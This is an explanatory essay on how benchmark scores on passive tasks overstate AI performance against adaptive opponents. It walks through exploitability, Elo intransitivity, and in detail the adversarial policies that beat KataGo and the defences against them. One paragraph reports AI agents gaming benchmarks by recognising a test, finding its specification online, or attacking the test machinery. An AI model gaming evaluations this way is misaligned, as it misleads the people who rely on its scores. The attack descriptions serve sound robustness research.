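# Why AI competence measured on passive tasks overstates competence against opponents

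## What changes when a task can fight back?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the tasks are things like answering questions with known answers or fixing broken programs. Researchers run many systems on the same tasks to compare them. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and forecasters use them to guess what the model will be able to do at work.

Some tasks involve another party whose interests conflict with the system's. A negotiating agent faces a seller who wants a higher price, and a fraud detector faces people whose income depends on getting past it. These people watch what the system does and adapt. A score from tasks that don't adapt can therefore be accurate for those tasks but a poor predictor of performance against opponents.

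Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, distinguished passive problems from opponents before AI benchmarks existed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society* (1954), he described two devils. The Augustinian devil is disorder, which may be hard to understand but doesn't change once a scientist has understood it. The Manichaean devil is trying to win, so it hides its policy and changes it as soon as anyone begins to discover it. Wiener thought nature was Augustinian, so a physicist can take his time and be judged by his best work. A chess player is limited by his worst moments, because an alert opponent is ready to exploit each mistake. Wiener added that carelessness at critical moments had spoiled his own chess but had not kept him from doing good science.

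### Passive tasks and adaptive opponents

A *passive task* is one whose content does not change in response to the system attempting it. An *adaptive opponent* is a person or program with opposed interests that changes its behaviour after observing the system.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry uses a river with three bridges to show how an opponent changes a task. One bridge is safe, one lies under a cliff that drops rocks (a 10% chance of death), and one is full of cobras (20%). A traveller who has time to study the rocks and snakes can rank the bridges and take the safe one. Now suppose an armed pursuer waits on the far bank and kills him if she has chosen the same bridge, but misses him otherwise. She would expect him at the safe bridge, and if he always takes it, he dies once she learns his habit. His best plan is to choose at random, taking the safe bridge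 about 30% of the time, the one with rocks 33%, and the one with cobras 37%, so he uses the most dangerous bridge most often. Even this plan gives him only roughly a 60% chance of surviving, wherever she waits, whereas without her he could cross safely every time.

Most familiar cases are easy to sort:

- An exam question is passive. Every candidate gets the same one. (Some computerised exams do pick harder questions after a right answer, but the examiner has no stake in the candidate's failure, so this is not an opponent either.)
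- A software bug is passive. The program responds to every edit, sometimes infuriatingly, but the bug does not move to wherever the programmer has yet to look.
- A chess opponent is adaptive, within the game and again before the rematch.
- A haggling seller is adaptive, with interests only partly opposed to the buyer's. Both would rather have a deal than no deal.
- A fraudster is adaptive over days or weeks. The bank blocks a payment, and the next one is smaller or goes through a different shop.

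Security engineers call a system subject to accidents Murphy's computer and one subject to a hostile opponent Satan's computer. In *Programming Satan's computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) asked why people kept finding bugs in cryptographic protocols years after publication, when a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. They attributed this to the opponent, who can alter any message at will. Schneier, in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that accidental faults occur at random, while an adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail at the worst possible moment. Boehme and Moore argue that game theory describes security problems better than probability theory does, because attackers can anticipate any simple probabilistic rule and plan around it. This matters for benchmarks because a benchmark percentage is an estimate of a probability.

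### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Benchmarks normally report *average-case performance*, which is how well a system does over a fixed distribution of inputs or rivals. *Worst-case performance* is how well it does when an opponent picks the inputs that hurt it most.

A worst-case result means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and what resources it has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes goals, knowledge and capabilities in the threat model, and argues that a defence proposed without one is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks under much the same headings. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security benchmark for language-model agents, treats the attacker's search budget as part of the measurement, because giving an attacker one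 try is a different test from giving it a thousand.

Game theory has an exact version of all this for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one particular, known opponent. Perfect play is a strategy that secures at least the value of the game on average, whoever sits opposite; *Approximate exploitability* (2020) gives the standard proof-ready definitions. *Exploitability* is then how much more a best response wins against a strategy than it could win against perfect play:

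exploitability(x) = max over y of u(y, x) − v

Here x is the strategy under examination, u(y, x) is the responder's expected payoff from playing y against it, and v is the payoff the responder would secure with perfect play. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses this form. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses the player's payoffs instead, subtracting the player's worst-case payoff from the value of the game, which gives the same number in a zero-sum game. Subtracting v matters in lopsided games because a player in the weaker position will lose something even with perfect play, and that loss is not a fault in the strategy.

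In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose the opponents in a test play rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. A bot that always plays paper wins 60% of its games and loses 20%, for an average score of +0.4, which is the highest any strategy can achieve against these opponents. But if a new opponent notices the pattern and plays scissors every time, the bot loses every game and its average falls to −1.

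| Player | Average against the test opponents | Against an opponent who notices | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.4 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper half the time, otherwise an even mix | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even mix of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper bot gets the best test score even though it is the most exploitable player. The test accurately measures performance against this pool, and a million more games against the same pool would only estimate the +0.4 more precisely. But a developer who keeps whichever bot scores highest will keep the paper bot.

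Whether that is a mistake depends on the share q of real opponents who notice the pattern. Always-paper averages 0.4 − 1.4q, which stays positive until q passes 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, the exploitable bot is still the better choice, at least until enough opponents hear about it.

The toy example shows that the two measures can diverge, but not that they must. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) played 43 bots, most of them entries from two programming competitions, against each other in matches of 1,000 throws. They recorded each bot's average winnings and the most it lost to any one rival. A bot named Phasenbott averaged +232 a match, yet one rival beat it by 112. Greenberg, which won the second competition, averaged +288 and never lost to any rival by more than 4. Greenberg keeps a set of predictions about its opponent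 and plays whatever has been working, so it profits from weak players without settling into a habit of its own. A program can therefore combine a high average with low exploitability, but the averages alone would not have shown that Greenberg did and Phasenbott did not.

The same experiment shows that measured exploitability can be too low. On average, the most damaging rival in the pool took 316 points off a bot. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms against each bot separately, the best of these took 420. A measurement from a finite set of attackers is therefore a lower bound, since a more patient attacker may take more. In large games, a lower bound is all that can be measured. Go has around 10^172 possible states, too many to compute an exact best response, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an *adversarial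 policy*, a program trained only to beat one particular victim. It beat superhuman Go engines but lost to amateurs.

Averages over rivals can also mislead, as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed with Elo ratings, the single-number skill scores used in chess. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so the predicted odds for paper against rock are even. Real programs can form the same kind of cycle. One version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings. Ranking players on one scale implies that if one player beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first will also beat the third, which isn't always true in contests between opponents.

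### Three things an opponent does

"Adaptive" covers several abilities, and a test can include one while leaving out the others.

An opponent chooses the inputs a system faces. A system that handles 99% of inputs correctly scores 99 on a benchmark, but an opponent who knows which inputs it gets wrong can beat it every time. The opponent does not need to learn during the attack, because it can find those inputs beforehand on a copy of the system. Wang and colleagues used a similar threat model, in which the victim's strategy is fixed and the attacker can query its neural network freely but cannot see the weights.

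An opponent also learns over repeated attempts. *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works against an image classifier that reveals only its final label. To get picture A misclassified, the attacker starts with a picture from another class and alters it gradually towards A, checking after each change that the classifier still assigns the other class. The final picture looks like A to a person, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Even the classifier's correct answers along the way help the attacker choose the next change. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security tests of AI agents leave out this learning and use a fixed attack strategy. Defences typically look worse when the attacker can query the system and refine the attack first.

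An opponent also reacts to the system's own moves. If a network administrator spots an intruder and locks the account, the intruder's next step no longer works. Classifiers can have defenders that react too. A defence named Blacklight compares incoming queries and rejects those that are too similar, which stops the step-by-step attack. Other researchers then built an attack that uses the rejections as a signal, so a defender's reactions can also give the attacker information.

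Reacting and learning can occur separately. A lock that jams after three wrong guesses reacts but doesn't learn. A fraud ring that reviews last month's failures is learning, even if nobody in it responded to any of the refusals at the time. Reaction can also make errors permanent. A coding agent that fails a test can usually edit the file and run the test again, but an intruder who trips an alarm may not get another session.

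### Other reasons a score can mislead

Some of the reasons AI systems do worse in deployment than expected have nothing to do with opponents. A forecast that doesn't separate these from the effects of opponents will apply the wrong correction.

One fault of static tests is contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data and the model recalls answers it should work out. Fresh questions fix this, but they wouldn't help with the paper bot, which would score the same +0.4 against a new set of opponents drawn from the same pool. *Agent Island* (2026) treats contamination as separate from the other fault of static tests, which is that they miss conflict between agents. In its game, modelled on the television show *Survivor*, AI agents must persuade their rivals to let them stay. Playing against live rivals reduces both faults.

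Another difference is ordinary messiness. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, warns that its own tasks are tidier than real work, with clear goals and little background to absorb. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) scored METR's tasks on 16 kinds of mess, such as irreversible mistakes and hidden scoring rules. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. That figure does not measure the effect of an opponent. One of the 16 factors is whether other agents or programs will exploit the system's weaknesses, but Kwa and colleagues write that none of their tasks required competing with humans or other agents. An opponent can also target the points where the system is weakest, which a vague instruction does not do.

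An AI can also inflate its score on a passive test by cheating. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, including agents on a web-search benchmark that recognised they were taking a test and looked for its specification online. It also cites an audit which found that agents could pass every task on some well-known coding benchmarks by attacking the test machinery. In these cases the AI adapts to a fixed benchmark, and the resulting score misstates its ability even on the test's own tasks, whereas the paper bot got its +0.4 without cheating.

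A real deployment can suffer from all of these at once. Few studies cleanly isolate the effect of opponents, which requires keeping the system and the task the same and changing only whether someone is fighting back.

### Defender, attacker or bargainer

An AI can face opponents as a defender, an attacker or a bargainer, and there is no reason to expect the gap between its performance on passive tasks and against opponents to be the same in each role. A defender, such as a fraud filter or an assistant that reads untrusted email, has to handle every attempt correctly, because the opponent needs only one success. An attacker needs only one success itself, and its main risk is that someone notices and shuts it out. A bargainer shares some interests with the other side, so both can lose if a deal fails. Zero-sum exploitability therefore doesn't fit bargaining, and a better measure is how much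 the two sides could have gained but didn't.

A model that plays one strategic game well can play another badly. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten open-weight language models against each other in five classic games. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, came first in a game where two firms choose how much to produce. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each must decide whether to swerve, it came second from last, well behind a Granite model with 3 billion. Results also depended on the opponent. A mid-sized Granite model refused to swerve in 96% of its rounds, while the smaller and larger Granite models always swerved, so an opponent does best to swerve against the first but not against the others.

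The models were fairly small and played single rounds, so none had a chance to adapt. The experiment therefore shows how uneven strategic skill is, but provides little evidence of how a learning opponent would affect it. It also shows that measuring such skill takes many repetitions. About five are enough to stabilize scores on a question-and-answer benchmark, but Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 per pairing before more runs stopped helping them tell the models apart.

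## How did a program that loses to amateurs beat superhuman Go engines?

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tried to build a program that would beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. Success looked unlikely, because if high average skill leads to good worst-case performance in any domain, it should do so in Go. KataGo had faced an opponent in every training game. Enthusiasts and professionals had also played against it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the weaknesses the team later found.

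Only a few of Go's rules matter here. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

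### How KataGo learned to play

KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself, a method called self-play. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

KataGo can also search before each move. It follows a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high policy probability or have turned out well so far, then adds one new position to the tree and evaluates it with the network. After a set number of these steps, it normally plays the move it has examined most. Training shifts the policy towards the moves the search favoured, and the value towards the result of the game. A better network improves the search, which produces better training games.

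Without search, KataGo plays at roughly the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is stronger than any human when it uses more than 128 search steps per move.

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play has no such guarantee. If a program finds an easy way to beat itself, further training will fix the weakness. But it trains only on positions that copies of itself reach, and there may be many losing positions that no copy would play towards.

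### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues used most of KataGo's training method, but their adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The team also changed how the adversary searches. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would play the way it does, which is sensible in self-play but wrong against KataGo. So whenever the adversary's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it sampled a move from KataGo's own policy network. This models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it does search. Running a full KataGo search at each of those positions is more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget, so the team did this sparingly.

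An adversary that started with random weights would lose every game to KataGo and might never have a win to learn from. It could still learn from lost games because KataGo's training method also makes the network predict side facts, such as who will end up owning each point. The team also used a curriculum, in which the adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed 50%. In the longer of the two training runs, once the adversary could beat the strongest version playing without search, the team let that version search, with 2 steps a move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072.

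The adversary used a much smaller network, which needs about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position as the largest KataGo network in these experiments.

With a design like this, the attacker might just become a better Go player, which wouldn't reveal a weakness in KataGo. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues tracked how much computation the adversary used and checked whether it could beat other opponents.

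### The passing trick

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to stop playing too early. It secured one corner of the board, let KataGo take the rest, and scattered a few weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could have captured most of those stones easily, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Instead it passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

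Human players would now agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Computer Go normally uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which have no such step. Under these rules, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86.

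On its own, this trick would have shown only an odd bug in endgame scoring, and it was fragile. Once KataGo searched even 32 steps a move, the adversary could no longer exploit it. The team also wrote a patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost every game. The patch hardly affected KataGo's general strength (the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one), but it created a small weakness, because in some rare positions passing is the only good move.

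### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo, and got a different adversary with a much more serious attack.

An expert player on the team went through one of the adversary's games move by move. KataGo, playing black with 1,600 search steps a move, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would have agreed. At move 20 the adversary began a small, apparently hopeless group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded the group, joining its own stones into a ring. From move 74 the adversary spent more than a hundred moves building a second wall around the ring, while KataGo mostly played elsewhere.

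The ring was now squeezed from both sides and running out of liberties. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved it with a straightforward move that someone with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo didn't play it, and lost the ring and the game. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before it.

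The adversary's results depended on how long KataGo searched:

| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | None | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are based on few games. With 50 games, a 72% win rate is consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the drop between one million steps and ten million could be chance. KataGo also had to spread the ten million steps over 1,024 parallel threads to finish in reasonable time, which weakens it somewhat. Even so, KataGo at that setting is far stronger than any human player, though each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

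When the attack fails, the adversary loses by a wide margin, because it gives up most of the board to set the trap and has no other way to win. In the sample games at ten million steps on *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5.

Training this adversary took just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, far more than the passing adversary took. Much of that computation was used to run KataGo's own search during the games, and the adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 steps.

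David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that a ring causes the error because the network evaluates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network can't detect that it has already counted those liberties. It counts them again and rates the group as very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play had given the network little training to correct this.

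Wang and colleagues tested part of this by taking positions that contained a ring and changing one or two stones to break it. They chose changes that didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group, but KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically. The differences inside the network were concentrated in a few channels of one late layer. These results are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though Wu's double-counting explanation remains a hypothesis.

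### Why more search didn't fix it

More search helps a program avoid traps because it can check its first impressions, but it doesn't expose every trap. The team's expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 steps of search, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000 steps, it found a winning move in eight.

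But the adversary's later training had included opponents that searched much more, and its traps had changed. The decisive mistake came on average 6.4 moves before the capture when KataGo searched 1,600 steps and 8.4 moves before it when KataGo searched ten million, which put the capture deeper in the search tree and made it harder to find. The expert then gave KataGo a billion steps to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost to the adversary at one million steps, and it chose a losing move in all five.

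The adversary itself gained nothing from searching beyond 600 steps a move. It was not winning by looking further ahead than KataGo.

### Other engines, and human imitators

A weakness found by querying one network might exist only in that network, so Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are far below the 97% it achieved against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still assumed that the opponent would reply like KataGo.

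A person does not need that assumption. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then played without computer help. On the online server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available there. According to *Human games*, the team's page of game records, the attack also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

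The adversary's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero is stronger evidence that the adversary is narrow than that Leela Zero is safe. Several engines shared the underlying weakness, and a person who understood it could adjust the details to each one.

Being stronger did not make KataGo safer, either. The adversary did well against a mid-training version of KataGo but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. The team's expert noticed something similar in an attack that the adversary used earlier in its training. The weak version seems to have made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

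### A circle that one rating cannot describe

Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won both games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points. The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. In these games its search assumed the human would play like KataGo, which may have made it play worse. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have helped much, because the adversary did badly even against some other versions of KataGo.

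The results therefore run in a circle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

Elo ratings cannot express this circle any more than the one between the two AlphaGo versions and Zen. The formula predicts the chance that player A beats player B from the gap between their ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

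A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 620 Elo points, which would put the adversary that far above KataGo at 4,096 steps. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at only 512 steps is already more than 600 points above the best human player. Together, these gaps imply that the best human should have less than one chance in a thousand of beating the adversary, but a novice played it twice and won both games.

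Elo's ratings for such players are a compromise that depends on who played whom. The adversary was rated a beginner on KGS, where it faced mostly ordinary players, but it would have ranked first in a pool of KataGo versions. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the same problem with "clones", meaning agents that perform alike. Adding clones of one agent to a pool can quickly make Elo's predictions worse. The paper also gives an example without a circle of wins, in which one agent usually beats both of the others but gets the same rating as an agent that beats only one.

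*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that there is still a single set of ratings Elo can settle on when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so an Elo leaderboard isn't evidence that the players belong on one scale. The paper proposes measuring intransitivity directly, from a table of each player's advantage over every other.

Another remedy is to give each player more than one number. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) breaks games down into components in which each player has two scores, u and v, and player i's edge over player j is

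u_i v_j − v_i u_j

If every player's v is 1, the edge is u_i − u_j, an ordinary Elo gap. If v can differ between players, three players evenly spaced around a circle can each beat the next. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), which compares several such systems, describes the two scores as skill and consistency, and observes that most real games combine a skill ranking with some cycles of this kind.

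These systems describe a circle well once somebody has found it. They would not have revealed KataGo's weakness in 2021, because a rating cannot reflect a match-up that nobody has played.

The comparison between KataGo and professionals is also a weak point in the circle. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength at these search settings rather than testing it against professionals. They added its Elo gap over ELF OpenGo to ELF OpenGo's gap over professionals, having noted that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They acknowledge that this assumes ratings add up at high levels of play. At ten million steps, only a very large error would matter, but relying on Elo is a little awkward because the paper itself shows how it can fail.

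### A second team, a second engine

At about the same time, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, attacked a different engine, a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi, running at 800 search steps a move. Their paper, *Approximate exploitability*, describes a general method for learning a best response. Similarly, it holds the opponent fixed, uses the opponent's policy during the search, and trains against increasing amounts of opponent search.

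Two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value output was trained played each other. One won about 77% of the games, an Elo lead of 207 points. But the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger version and only 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them the usual way, by playing them against each other, would have picked the version that lost more often to the attacker.

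That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because both percentages are lower bounds on how often an attacker could win. When Timbers and colleagues trained the attacker with a curriculum, starting against an AlphaZero limited to one search step and working up to 800, its win rate rose to around 90%. (Wang and colleagues read the published curves as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 steps.) The attack without the curriculum fell far short of that rate, so it could also have ranked the two versions wrongly.

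The AlphaZero replica was probably a weaker opponent than KataGo at its higher settings. DeepMind never released it, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate its strength indirectly, and their estimates range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman. In the experiment, a separate team using a separate engine also found that a self-taught program could play at professional level and still lose most of its games to an opponent trained against it.

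### Which objections survive?

The most discussed objection concerned scoring. One critic in the discussion thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* argued that KataGo plays by the rules humans use and would have won the passing games under them, though the critic later called the matter less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20% of KataGo's training data used those rules, depending on which small differences one ignores. The cyclic attack captures KataGo's stones, so its wins don't depend on the scoring rules as the passing attack's do.

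KataGo lost to cyclic attacks slightly more often without the patch, so the patch did not create this weakness.

The attackers could also query KataGo's network as much as they liked, and few real opponents have that kind of access. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that developers may reasonably care more about ordinary performance if attackers cannot probe the system. This objection applies only partly to the cyclic attack. Using the attack requires no access, as Pelrine showed against a bot that the team had nothing to do with, but finding it took about a million games against a private copy. That is a modest obstacle if anyone can download the target system or one that shares its weaknesses. The Go results are much weaker evidence about a system that is closed, limits the number of attempts and resembles nothing public.

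The cyclic attack does not answer the remaining objection that KataGo could not learn between games. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would study the game and be hard to beat that way again, whereas JBXKata005 was unchanged when it began its fifteenth game against Pelrine. Wang and colleagues chose a fixed victim because developers commonly deploy models with fixed weights, and the result holds for such models until someone retrains them. In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training, and the original adversary won almost no games until the adversary's makers trained it further.

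## Can the weakness be trained away?

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other defences. Four of the five authors had worked on the original attack, so they could train a new attacker against each defended program.

This let them test the defences in two ways. *Static evaluation* uses a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand, here the adversaries that already existed. *Adaptive evaluation* uses an attacker that learns from the defence's responses. All three defended programs almost always beat the original adversary, but they lost most of their games to a newly trained one, even when they used enough search to play at least as well as top humans.

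### Why Go should be easy to defend

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it looked like one of the easiest games in which to build a program without exploitable weaknesses. KataGo is so far above human level that it could give up some strength to become harder to exploit and still play at a superhuman level. An opponent can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, which leaves far fewer ways to attack than a chatbot's open text box. Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attack, because perfect play is unexploitable, whereas an image classifier trained to resist manipulated pictures may do worse on ordinary ones.

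The defenders also knew what to look for, since an amateur can beat the cyclic attack virtually every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. This is easy because the inside group has few liberties and no good way to gain more. Tseng and colleagues therefore decided that a robust program shouldn't lose through blunders an ordinary player would avoid. They also wanted training an attacker against the program to take a lot of compute, and they wanted extra search to help the program recover from its mistakes.

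### Hand-made positions

To repair the weakness, Wu began starting some of KataGo's self-play games in December 2022 from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. These made up 0.08% of the games at first. Go players online kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added those, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Training worked against the original adversary. The KataGo network released in May 2023, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, and later networks stopped losing to it at all. But further training the adversary against a defended network brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%. Tseng and colleagues put the computation required at 8% of that used for the defence, and the new attack was only a slight variation on the old one.

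That 8% appears to compare about 1,450 GPU-days of extra training for the attacker with the roughly 18,400 that KataGo's training run used between the start of the repair and May 2024. (A GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day, here a V100, an older data-centre chip.) Nearly all of the 18,400 went on ordinary self-play, which KataGo would have done anyway. The figure shows that an attack takes little compute compared with training a top Go program, but not that attacking takes less compute than defending.

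Wu and the attackers responded to each other over several rounds. Wang and colleagues had already retrained their adversary to win 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues trained it further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. They also trained a separate adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings. It found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack.

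In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but Go's superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary has arranged the stones so that one of its dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. The adversary was trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 91% of games at 512 search steps but did much worse when KataGo searched deeply.

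In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 steps had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the ring adversary's at 4,096 steps had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 one. It learned to make KataGo build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 steps and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training while it was still improving because games against a deeply searching KataGo had come to require a lot of compute.

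### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks people have already noticed. The second defence, iterated adversarial training, automates the search for new ones. Tseng and colleagues started with the original KataGo and adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

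In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 search steps. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries' strategies were very weak by ordinary standards.

After the ninth defence, the team trained a final adversary. It won 59% of games when the defended system searched 4,096 steps and 42% when it searched 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against a version that searched more than 512.

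This last adversary was the product of the whole series, but a real attacker might see only the finished program. So the team trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate versions. One started from the same early, ringless version that had led to the gift attack, but still ended up with a ring attack. It encourages KataGo to connect its stones with bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the other player can still connect through the remaining space. At the end, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo fills the gap to protect it, which uses up the ring's last liberty, when it could have captured any of several adversary stones instead.

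This adversary won 81% of games at 512 steps, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the hardened program. That total includes all of KataGo's original training, but the attack still used only about a fifth of the computation that the defence added, including the training of the adversaries it faced. At 4,096 steps the adversary won just 4% of games, a figure also given on the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*. The other new adversary, which begins its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 steps and 5% at 4,096.

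Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train KataGo to beat them. Defending against an existing attack therefore takes much less compute than producing a new one to learn from, and each round produced only one attack.

The hardened KataGo had also become weaker at ordinary Go. The original version won 66% of the games between them when each used 4,096 search steps. Strength and safety conflicted under this training method, though they may not conflict in perfect play.

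### A different kind of network

All the engines known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks, though this is a guess for Golaxy and FineArt, which are closed-source. In a convolutional network, each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, and Wu's double-counting explanation depends on this local processing. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, lets every point use information directly from every other point. If convolution were the cause, a transformer might not have the weakness.

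Nobody had trained a strong Go program of this kind by self-play, so Tseng and colleagues trained one, using 563 GPU-days. Their program won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 search steps.

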